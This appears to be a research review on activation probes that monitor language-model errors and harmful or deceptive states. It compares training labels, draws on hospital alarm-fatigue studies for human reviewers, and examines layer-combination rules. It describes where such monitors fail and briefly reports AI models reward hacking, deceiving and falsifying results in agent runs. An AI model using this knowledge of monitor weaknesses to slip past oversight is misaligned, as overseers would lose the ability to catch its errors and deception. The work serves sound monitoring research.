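The detection result is reliable for errors of this type. Keeping all versions of a problem out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When the researchers left one kind of error out of training, the probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91.

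The failure result is much weaker evidence than it looks. Goel and colleagues never trained a probe on the spoiled-answer label. They trained the detector to give every planted error a high score, so its training didn't teach it to rank one planted error above another. The result shows that a detector's score can't be used to predict failure, but not whether another probe could predict it from the same activations.

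The comparison group also doesn't suit the purpose of most monitors. The models solved only 23 to 31% of the clean problems, and Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning solved 12.8%. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 clean problems, and planted errors make 6 of those answers wrong. The other 24 stay right, and about 70 are wrong with or without the planted error. The test counts all 94 as cases where the probe should score low, but someone who wants to catch wrong answers would consider an alarm on any of the 70 justified.

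Also, few answers changed. Goel and colleagues report that accuracy usually fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, although Qwen3-4B without extended reasoning lost only 1.2. They ran 258 traces per model across three conditions, which works out to 86 problems, so a loss of 4 to 8 points is a net change of three to seven answers. With six spoiled answers among 86, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it would be hard to rule out a true value of 0.7.

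With extended reasoning, the planted error cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 12.8% to 1.2%, or from 11 correct answers to 1. The last column in that row mostly measures whether the probe separates solvable problems from unsolvable ones, which has little to do with which errors survive.

Finally, the errors were in text that the model read, where a wrong sum conflicts with the numbers around it. A model's own mistake may leave no such conflict, since the computation that would reveal it is the one that went wrong. The models also had little opportunity to correct errors in writing. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B's answers to the corrupted problems averaged 18 tokens.

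### A predictor that seemed to work

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used the outcome label from the start, labelling each reasoning trace by whether its final answer was wrong. They trained a linear probe on 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and tested it on 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own stated confidence and 0.82 for checking whether five attempts agreed. On four other models, the probe's held-out AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

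The probe read the last token of the finished trace, when the model could no longer correct its answer. That is useful for holding back a bad answer before the user sees it, but it doesn't show that a probe can predict from an error midway through the trace whether the model will fix it.

Yuan and colleagues tested a probe on 89 traces, where it scored 0.79 after the first step of reasoning and 0.80 at the last token. They take this as a sign that the model registers its errors from the start. But many errors occur after the first step, and such a high early score could instead reflect how hard the problem is.

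Bulut gives a formula for checking this. AUROC compares a wrong attempt with a right one, and the two can come from the same problem or from different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share of such pairs that come from the same problem, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and a probe can score well just by recognising hard problems. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. These scores reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the solution itself. Bulut also rebuilt a probe that Joey David published in 2025, which reads the first few tokens of a solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them.

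Yuan and colleagues ran their own within-problem check, with five attempts at each of 50 problems. In four models, wrong attempts scored 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher than right attempts at the same problem. If the scores follow bell curves, those gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69. For Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the headline result of 0.95, the gap was 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. This estimate is rough because only 18 problems had both right and wrong attempts from that model. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right attempts scored higher than wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

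Even a signal that differs between answers to the same problem may have little to do with errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a probe could identify the correct one of two answers to the same question before either had been stated. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs in which the model committed to the wrong answer earlier, but in only 52% of the rest. It seems to have responded mainly to how soon the model would answer.

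Knowing that a problem is hard is still useful, because users should be warned when they ask a question that the model usually gets wrong. But a developer can often judge difficulty from the question alone, and difficulty doesn't show whether the model corrected its error in a particular attempt.

### What changes when the label changes

The two results are compatible because the probes had different labels and the tests compared different groups. A probe that responds to problem difficulty would score well in Yuan's test, where wrong answers fall mostly on hard problems. The same probe would score below 0.5 in Goel's test, because an error can make an answer wrong only on a problem the model can otherwise solve, while most of the comparison cases are problems it can't.

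A cleaner test keeps the activations fixed and varies the label. Subhnil and colleagues did this with two sizes of Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. They trained one probe on whether the final answer was right, and another on continuation values for the traces that ended wrong. They then compared near misses, where the model could still have recovered at every point they checked, with failures where recovery was possible at first until one step made it nearly impossible.

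With the larger model, the outcome-trained probe gave the trace with the fatal step a better score than the near miss 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the probe trained on continuation values. The probes also differed in other design choices, so the label may not explain the whole reversal, but training on outcomes doesn't guarantee that a probe will respond to recoverability. At a threshold of 0.5, the outcome-trained probe missed 81% of the traces with a fatal step and 47% of the near misses, so it was worse at catching the errors the model was least able to undo.

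Continuation values have not yet produced a good forecaster, though they seem to be the natural remedy. Subhnil and colleagues trained a related probe to estimate the value at each step, and its average error was larger than if it had always predicted zero.

Prediction works much better immediately before an output. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small Gemma model sums such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign. Some of their probes decoded both the first digit the model was about to write and the first digit of the true sum, and flagged an error when the two differed. Most of their methods were right more than 90% of the time on a set in which half the model's answers were wrong. On sums inside longer word problems, they were right 80 to 90% of the time.

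A probe that predicts an error in the sum is predicting an error in the output if the sum is the whole task. When the sum is one step in a word problem, the same probe only detects that an error is about to occur, and the model may still correct it. A developer therefore has to decide which output matters before choosing a label.

The choice can also matter in safety monitoring. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final reply would be safe. On one test set, classifiers that flagged harmful content in the reasoning had an F1 score of about 52, where F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate on a scale of 0 to 100. A linear probe on activations, trained on whether the reply was safe, scored 69. The training label wasn't the only reason for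 the probe's higher score, since a text classifier trained on the same outcomes scored only 44.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label more directly. They trained some probes on labels for whether harmful content was present, and others on labels for whether the model's own reply was harmful. In five Qwen and Llama models, the probes trained on content labels predicted harmful replies almost as well as those trained on reply labels, with AUROCs at most 0.03 lower. In two Gemma models, their AUROCs were 0.10 to 0.12 lower. In mathematics, probes trained to detect faulty reasoning predicted wrong final answers poorly, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76 on one set of problems and 0.31 to 0.76 on another.

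Presence labels are easier to get, because a developer can take them from existing datasets without running the model. They are probably good enough when the detected state usually carries through to the output. In mathematical reasoning it often doesn't, because the model corrects errors and abandons some lines of reasoning.

### When a corrected error still matters

An alarm may be useful even for a corrected error, which this report has so far counted as harmless, because the right answer depended on whatever corrected the error. Deng tested this by measuring each item's wrong-dip in the intact model and then compressing the model.

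In one set of tests, Deng replaced weight matrices in the late layers with simpler approximations. Items with large dips were 3 to 7 times more likely to flip to the wrong answer than items with small dips. Deleting some late layers gave a similar pattern in two larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the items that failed had an average dip of 1.22, compared with 0.43 for those that did not. In Llama-3-8B, the averages were 1.94 and 0.62.

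The dip did not predict failures after quantization, which stores every weight with fewer bits and so slightly damages the whole model. The size of the right answer's final lead predicted those failures better. This contrast supports the idea that large-dip items depend on late layers in particular. The range of 3 to 7 is less certain, because it comes from models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one behind the factor of 7 about 3.5% of the time.

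Fine-tuning can change the size of the dip without affecting accuracy, but these differences also mattered under compression. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in five ways, producing dips between 0.06 and 0.66. After the middle layers were compressed, the two versions with the smallest dips were still 97.5% accurate, compared with 85 to 90% for the others.

Errors can matter even when the final answer is correct, if someone will rely on the reasoning too. The two traces in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* that lacked a valid argument still reached the correct answer, so an outcome label would mark them as harmless. Giving the monitor the correct answer doesn't help, because the model's answer matches it.

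Internal states that involve deception or harmful intent may matter in themselves. A wrong running total means little once the model has corrected it, but a plan to deceive the user is evidence about what the model might do next time, even if the model drops the plan. Outcome labels omit that evidence. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success, often appear in activations while the text still looks harmless.

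Labelling such states is hard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that to call a behaviour strategic deception, a researcher has to reason about what the model would have done in other situations. One workaround is to label statements that the model makes while believing them untrue. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does something similar with multiple-choice questions. It keeps only questions that the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, adds a hint that favours another answer, and counts a switch as deceptive, although the hint could also change what the model believes. This workaround can't label a plan that the model drops, because the plan produces no false statement.

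Some developers instead label each case by whether the prompt told the model to deceive, a practice that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses. A probe trained this way may detect the instruction and miss deception that nobody asked for.

These are good reasons to study corrected errors, but most of them don't call for an alarm while the model is running. A live monitor has no paired prompt from which to measure a wrong-dip. The dip helps developers decide whether and how to compress the model, which they do once per version, so Deng recommends checking it before compression.

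An offline audit also suits deception probes because it can tolerate more false alarms than a live monitor that interrupts work. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) detected falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%. An auditor can accept the looser threshold, or an even looser one, because nobody is waiting for the model and the aim is to estimate how often the probed state occurs.

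*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* assigns early warning to activation monitors and later auditing to judges that read the output. Early warning is valuable when an agent could do irreversible damage before anyone reads its output. The operator then needs to know whether the agent will act, so the alarm should predict actions. If the model suppresses an internal state, the monitor can record it for a later audit without interrupting anyone.

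The table gives the target that suits each purpose.

| Purpose | What the probe should predict | Training label | How to treat a corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an output | This output will be wrong or harmful if nobody intervenes | What the same version of the model produced when left alone, or the share of continuations that went wrong | As a false alarm |
| Warn a user | This answer is likely to be wrong, including because the question is hard | Whether the finished answer was wrong | As a false alarm, unless the user will rely on the reasoning |
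| Audit a model | An error, or a deceptive or harmful state, is present at some point | Whether the state was present, with a separate record of whether it reached the output | As a finding to count and investigate |

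## What false alarms cost the people and systems that answer them

When a monitor flags an error that the model was about to correct, any harm comes from the response to the alarm. Someone who checks it loses time and may take the next one less seriously, and a program that makes the model redo its work can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Most of the evidence about the effects on people comes from hospitals.

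### How many alarms one patient sets off

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues logged every alarm from five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, or about 1,250 a day for each occupied bed. Most were silent messages on the monitor's screen. Audible alarms came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

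Other figures for intensive care are of the same order. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, and *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) cites about 820, with a high of 1,503. Human observers record far fewer. In *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014) counted 426 alarms in 40 hours in a coronary care unit, or 10.6 an hour. The San Francisco monitors sounded nearly eight times an hour at each bed. An observer is unlikely to notice the silent messages that a log records, and hospitals set their monitors differently.

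Averages don't show how unevenly alarms are distributed among patients. One San Francisco patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat at 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the patient set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### Why the published shares differ

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covers 24 observational studies. The share of alarms that warranted action ranged from under 1% to 36%. It was highest on adult wards, at 20 to 36%, compared with 3 to 13% in children's intensive care units and 1% on one children's ward. Only four studies met the review's criteria for a lower risk of bias, which included a clear definition of "actionable" and two independent reviewers who were not caring for the patient at the time.

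Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of a bad alarm. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Reviewers then judged separately whether each alarm correctly reflected the patient's condition and whether it called for action. The percentages below follow from their counts for 2,445 alarms about the patient's condition.

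| | Misread the patient | Read correctly, no action needed | Needed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.4% | 62.7% | 12.9% |
| General ward | 61.1% | 37.9% | 1.0% |

Researchers could report a false-alarm rate of either 24% or 87% from the same intensive care recordings. The alarms in the middle column correspond to alarms on self-corrected errors, and they were by far the largest group in intensive care. Heart-rate alarms were an extreme case. Of these, 95.4% were accurate but only 1.0% needed action, so a more accurate sensor would have spared the nurses almost none of them.

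The share of false alarms also depends on the type of alarm. Drew and colleagues had nurse scientists check 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, and 88.8% were false in the narrow sense that the rhythm had not occurred. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a false share of only 15.3%. One reason may be the mix of alarms studied. Among the filmed alarms in intensive care, 84% of those for blood pressure were valid, compared with only 3% of those for less critical rhythm disturbances, so a study restricted to rhythm alarms will tend to find a much larger share of false ones.

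A few patients can also dominate a result. One San Francisco patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels, accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 rhythm alarms. Even if all of those were false, excluding this patient would lower the false share only from 88.8% to about 80%. Most rhythm alarms would still be false, though the exact share depends considerably on this one patient.

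The share of alarms that are actionable can be much smaller than the share that are true, depending on how "actionable" is defined. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and that patient's implanted device ended every episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which treatment guidelines call for drugs. So 13% of the alarms were true, but only 0.3% were actionable by the 30-second rule. Paine and colleagues use the 0.3% figure.

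The share of hospital alarms that needed no action is a better benchmark for an activation monitor than the share that were misreadings, which leaves out the alarms that correspond to self-corrected errors. But the share that needed no action still varies too much between wards to predict anything about a language model.

### Whether needless alarms slow nurses down

In 2010, the press reported the death of a patient whose heart stopped after the monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause, according to Drew and colleagues. Cases like this made alarm fatigue a national safety priority in the United States, but we can't tell from them how often needless alarms delay a response, or by how much.

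Whenever a potentially critical alarm sounded with no staff in the room, Bonafide and colleagues timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The last column gives the response time estimated by a statistical model.

| Setting | Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
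|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response times double or triple from the quietest patients to the noisiest. On the ward, though, the median response to the noisiest patients was slightly faster than to the others. The slowing appeared only among the longest response times, with a quarter of the alarms going unanswered for nearly an hour or more. If alarm fatigue works like this, an average or median response time can look acceptable while some alarms get hardly any response.

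The needless alarms may not have caused the delay. The noisiest intensive care group contained only 27 alarms. The study had too few nurses and patients to adjust for differences between them, and a patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may differ from other patients in ways that also keep a nurse busy. The nurse may also have learned, correctly, that this patient's alarms were usually harmless. Bonafide and colleagues call the work exploratory for these reasons.

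A larger study at the same hospital did not reproduce the effect. It covered 551 hours of video, 100 patients and 38 nurses on one unit, which let the researchers account for nurse and patient characteristics. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of recent non-actionable alarms was not associated with response time. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift. They responded faster when they had only one patient, had less than a year's experience, or had responded to the same patient's alarm before.

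Nurses in the same study also seem to have been selective about which alarms they answered slowly. They took seven minutes on average to answer an alarm, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable. The second average rests on few cases, because Becker's Hospital Review, in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, reports only 50 actionable alarms among 11,745. Still, the difference affects how to interpret the 2015 study's result. That study classed alarms as potentially critical by their type alone, and nearly all the alarms it recorded on the ward needed no action, so slow responses to those may have delayed very little necessary help.

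A study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, which Paine and colleagues review, fits neither result neatly. It timed nurses' responses to low-oxygen alarms on an adult ward. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach the quarter with the fewest. The difference was only just statistically significant, and response time had no association with exposure to false alarms. If anything slowed the nurses, it was the total number of alarms rather than the number that were false.

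Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms that could explain such results. In cognitive overload, people have too much work or spend too much effort separating useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitization, people stop reacting to an alert after seeing it too often. Slower responses late in a shift and to patients with many alarms fit overload better, and the 2017 null result counts against desensitization, at least over two hours. The distinction affects the remedy, because hiring more reviewers relieves overload but doesn't change the proportion of needless alarms each reviewer sees.

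### What people do when they have only the alarm to go on

Laboratory experiments show the effects of false alarms more clearly than observations on hospital wards do. Bonafide and colleagues cite two experiments from 1995 to support the claim that people exposed to many false alarms quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond to them more slowly, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. One, by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, concerns probability matching, in which the share of alarms people answer roughly equals the share that are real.

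Probability matching works badly when a reviewer can't tell real alarms from false ones. Raghav's probe for leaked secrets raised about 129 alarms, of which 31, or 24%, were real. A reviewer who answered a random 24% of the alarms would catch about 7 of those 31 leaks. Counting the leaks the probe missed, the probe and reviewer together would catch about 20% of all leaks, down from the 82% the probe detected. A reviewer who thought catching a leak was worth four needless checks would do better to answer every alarm. Otherwise, it would be better to switch the monitor off.

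Nurses, by contrast, know the patient and often the type of alarm. In a survey of 56 neonatal nurses, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* found that only 23% go straight to the room when a critical alarm sounds. Before deciding whether to go, nurses look at a handheld device and consider other information, such as the infant's background, but an observer would find it hard to distinguish this from neglect.

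*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* comes closer to isolating the effect of needless alarms. Its researchers randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to one of two versions of the same simulated shift. One version had 18 alarms, of which 8 were actionable. The other had 11, because it left out 7 of the 10 non-actionable alarms. Participants also had to phone the pharmacy, enter blood results and give pain medicine. They dealt with 68.9% of the alarms in the 18-alarm version and 86.7% in the 11-alarm version. Of the alarms they addressed, they made errors on 9.5% in the first version and 2.6% in the second.

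These percentages are weaker evidence for removing needless alarms than they seem, because they work out to about 12 alarms addressed in the longer sequence and between 9 and 10 in the shorter. Both numbers are large enough to include all 8 actionable alarms, so participants could have dealt with every important alarm in both versions and skipped only unimportant ones. The lower error rate is better evidence of a benefit, as is the lower workload that participants reported, although the workload score fell only from 57.6 to 52.4.

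### Reported fatigue is a different measure

Many studies ask staff how tired of alarms they feel or how alarms affect their work. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites a finding that fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and found mostly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. These counts give weak and strong studies the same weight. In some hospitals, staff turned the alarms off on purpose, a change in behaviour that response-time studies would miss because a disabled alarm has no response time.

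People can report less fatigue from an alarm as it becomes worthless. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some clinicians said they felt less fatigue from poor-quality alerts, and one explained that staff did not rely on those alerts in the first place. A developer who surveyed such users about a monitor would find them content even though they had stopped using it.

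Researchers at the Charité have since validated a questionnaire that covers both the stress of alarms and how staff cope with them. When Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had used it to test a remedy. They said it was unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms, or raising the share of informative alarms, reduces alarm fatigue. The common advice to cut false alarms to prevent fatigue is plausible and has some support from the simulator study, but hospitals have not established that it works.

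### When a program answers the alarm

A program can handle every alarm equally thoroughly, so the number of alarms matters less than how each response affects an answer that was already right.

Goel and colleagues tested three automatic responses on arithmetic problems with a planted error. Whenever their probe flagged a step, the program did one of the following:

- It added an instruction to recheck before the model went on.
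- It had the model regenerate the previous step from scratch, and continued from the new version.
- It sampled several versions of the current step and kept the one with the lowest probe score.

Sun and colleagues tested rechecks differently. When their detector flagged a sum in a word problem, the program added a comment that the step looked suspicious or wrong, then restated the sum up to the equals sign so that the model had to work it out again. The detector flagged 200 steps, 178 of them wrong and 22 right. The counts for the rechecks are calculated from the percentages they report.

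| Response to the alarm | Tested on | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to recheck (Goel) | 65 problems with planted errors | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the previous step (Goel) | the same 65 | 21 | 16 |
| Sample several versions (Goel) | the same 65 | 4 | 1 |
| Redo the sum, mild wording (Sun) | 200 flagged steps | 21 | 0 |
| Redo the sum, strongest wording (Sun) | the same 200 | 16 | 1 |

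Goel's counts are for Qwen2.5-3B. Regenerating the step turned 16 right answers wrong. All 65 problems contained a planted error, so the model had reached those 16 answers despite the error, and the alarms had flagged errors that would have done no harm. Goel and colleagues don't report how many answers were right before the intervention. Even at the 31% accuracy that their best model reached on clean problems, only about 20 of the 65 answers would have been right, and regenerating the step would have spoiled most of them.

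Regenerating still had the larger net gain in accuracy, at five answers compared with three for sampling. But it was much riskier, because it changed the correctness of 37 answers, while sampling changed five. A user whose right answer became wrong would be entitled to complain. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling corrected four wrong answers and made no right ones wrong. Goel and colleagues estimate that sampling takes roughly ten times the normal computing time at the rate their alarms fired.

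The effect of regenerating depended on the kind of error, though the groups were small. When the planted error was a wrong unit, such as hours for minutes, regenerating corrected seven wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. When it was a wrong percentage base, regenerating corrected two and made four wrong. A program could choose its response based on the kind of error if it had that information, but the probe detects only that something is wrong.

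Regenerating the suspect step also lowered the alarm rate without a matching gain in correct answers. The probe fired on 96 to 100% of the traces with planted errors, but on only 32 to 39% after regeneration. The model had removed the planted value but often replaced it with a new mistake or went wrong later, so a developer who took the lower alarm rate as proof that the repair had worked would have been misled.

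Rechecks were much safer, largely because they changed so little. In Goel's experiment they had no effect on any of the 65 answers, although according to the paper's abstract they broke answers about as often as they rescued them. In Sun's, the mild wording left all 22 correct steps alone but fixed only 11.8% of the wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten true alarms led to a recheck that didn't fix the error. The strongest wording, which told the model that the step was definitely wrong, fixed fewer errors and changed one correct step.

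Sun's false alarms were also easier to recover from, because the detector had flagged correct steps, and a model that has just done a sum correctly will probably do it correctly again. None of the 22 false alarms involved an error that the model would have repaired later, so the experiment doesn't show whether a recheck would interrupt such a repair.

How often an automatic response helps depends on the monitor's precision as well. Suppose a response fixes a share $r$ of the wrong answers it is applied to and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones, and let $p$ be the monitor's precision for wrong answers. The average gain in right answers per alarm is

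$$p\,r - (1-p)\,b$$

which is positive only when

$$p > \frac{b}{r+b}$$

With the strongest wording, $r$ is 9.0% and $b$ is 1 in 22, or 4.5%, so the response helps only if precision is above about 34%. Sun's detector had a precision of 89%, partly because about half the steps in the test set were wrong. In ordinary use, where most steps are right, precision could easily fall below 34%, and the response would then do more harm than good.

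The mild wording had a $b$ of zero out of 22, so it appears to have no such limit, but the true rate could be as high as about 13%. That would put the break-even precision at 52%. A response that worked as well as the trained reflection in *REIN*, which fixed 11% of wrong drafts and spoiled 0.9% of right ones, would break even at a precision of about 8%. That 0.9% is more believable because it comes from more than 2,400 right drafts. Before letting an alarm trigger any rewriting, a developer should measure $b$ on several hundred right answers, including ones in which the model had corrected an error.

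### From nurses to people who review AI systems

None of these hospital studies involved people reviewing alerts from an AI system, so applying their results to such reviewers takes some inference. The time spent on false alarms can be calculated the same way in both settings. If checking an alarm takes $t$ minutes and a fraction $p$ of alarms are real, finding one real problem takes $t/p$ minutes on average. At three minutes a check, reviewers using Raghav's monitor would spend 12.5 minutes for each leak it caught. If only one call in a thousand leaked, the expected precision would be 1.5%, and they would spend more than three hours per leak caught.

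People reviewing alarms from activation monitors may be less able than nurses to pick out the ones that matter. The children's hospital in Bonafide's 2015 study sent alarms to nurses' phones as a room number and the word "monitor". A probe score alone gives a reviewer about as little information. The nurses knew their patients, but someone reviewing alarms from thousands of unrelated conversations has no such background. That reviewer is closer to a participant in a laboratory experiment, so the cry-wolf effect could be stronger than it was on the ward. Showing the reviewer the task, the flagged passage and what the model did next would provide some of the missing context.

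An alarm about an error that the model would correct itself can build or erode reviewers' trust in the monitor, depending on whether the model keeps running until they look. A patient's oxygen level can recover while the nurse is still on the way, and the nurse then learns that the alarm was needless. But if an activation monitor stops the model until someone has looked, the model can't correct its error, so the reviewer finds a real mistake and counts the alarm as a good one. Reviewers would then have no reason to lose trust in the monitor, however many of its alarms were unnecessary, and their verdicts would greatly overstate its precision. If the model instead keeps running while the alarm waits in a queue, the reviewer finds a right answer and may well conclude that the probe is broken.

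Fatigue would probably take a different form too. Tired nurses respond to alarms late, but a tired reviewer who must approve an action before an agent can continue has a strong incentive to respond at once, because the work is blocked until they do. The nearest hospital equivalent is alerts in electronic patient records. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An operator who tracked only response times would see such reviewers getting faster and might mistake this for improvement. A better measure is how many harmful requests they approve, which an operator can find out by adding known harmful requests to the queue.

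## Combining readings across layers

A monitor's owner can avoid some of these problems by discarding alarms on corrected errors before anyone has to respond to them. When a model's later layers correct an error from earlier ones, evidence of the correction is available before the model writes the token. Whether that evidence affects the alarm depends on how the monitor combines its scores from different layers.

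### Three errors under four rules

Suppose a 32-layer model has a separate probe at every fourth layer, each trained to score how likely it is that an error is present. The invented scores below are for an error the model corrects, one it carries to the output, and one it makes only in its last few layers.

| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
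| Lasting error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Late error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

An ideal monitor would raise an alarm on the lasting and late errors only. With a threshold of 0.5, four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Corrected error | Lasting error | Late error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score over the layers | 0.90, alarm | 0.90, alarm | 0.90, alarm |
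| Mean score | 0.45, no alarm | 0.65, alarm | 0.34, no alarm |
| At least five of eight layers above 0.5 | 4 layers, no alarm | 6 layers, alarm | 2 layers, no alarm |
| Any of layers 12 to 20 above 0.5, confirmed by layer 28 | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |

The maximum is the worst rule for corrected errors, because a low score at a later layer can't cancel a high score at an earlier one. All three cases have a maximum of 0.90, so no threshold can separate them. Each added layer also creates another chance of a false alarm. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) gives an example involving whole models, using a tool that detects removed safety training and treats a low score as the warning sign. The tool missed an altered version of Gemma 2, so the researchers checked whether the lowest score over a wide range of layers would have caught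 it. The altered model's lowest score was 3.12, but the original scored 3.21 at the same layer, and the two were nearly indistinguishable elsewhere. In practice, a threshold loose enough to catch the altered model would have flagged the original too.

The mean dilutes a wrong-dip (the stretch of middle layers that favours a wrong answer) without removing it. In the example, the mean gives the right result for the corrected error but scores that harmless case higher than the late error, so no threshold gets all three cases right. *Telling FIBS* tests a monitor that averages separate probes at up to six layers, spread evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Three of the six layers come before the depth at which Deng's largest models typically settled, so up to half of the average could come from layers where the model had not yet corrected itself.

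A vote measures how much of the model's depth an error lasts for, regardless of how high the scores are. The corrected error would trigger a rule that needed four layers but not one that needed five. A stricter vote could therefore help with corrected errors, but it would miss more late ones. Research on human voters seems to favour looser rules. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. They performed best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules. But those voters disagreed because the display was noisy. In a wrong-dip, the readings from the middle layers can all correctly indicate an error, and the designer still wants the monitor to stay silent.

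Requiring confirmation by a late layer classifies the first two cases correctly but misses the late error, because no middle-layer reading triggered a provisional alarm. The designer could drop the first condition and read only layer 28, which would classify all three cases correctly.

### Picking one layer

The simplest rule is to read a single layer, usually the one that scores best on validation data, meaning labelled cases kept out of training. Which layer scores best depends on what the labels record. If they record whether an error is present, the best layer may lie in the middle of the wrong-dip, where errors are easiest to see. Labels that record whether the output was wrong favour a layer after most corrections, because a monitor reading a layer inside the dip will do badly, giving high scores to both corrected and lasting errors.

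The best layer for one model can be a poor choice for another. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token in three models of similar size. On questions about films, wrong answers were easiest to detect from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but from the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The best position for Mistral was about 7 AUROC points below the best position for each of the other two. (One AUROC point is 0.01.)

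Choosing the layer in advance can work reasonably well. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests probes for hostile instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. The researchers chose the middle layer before looking at any test data. That layer was the best one for three of their six models. Its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's for two others and 0.08 below for the sixth, whose best layers were early.

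The right layer can also differ between tasks. On Deng's questions about who did what to whom, three models settled at 53 to 64% of their depth. A probe at 60% would fall after the correction in some of these models and before it in others. A designer who relies on one layer should therefore choose it using the tasks the monitor will cover.

### How much evidence the extra layers add

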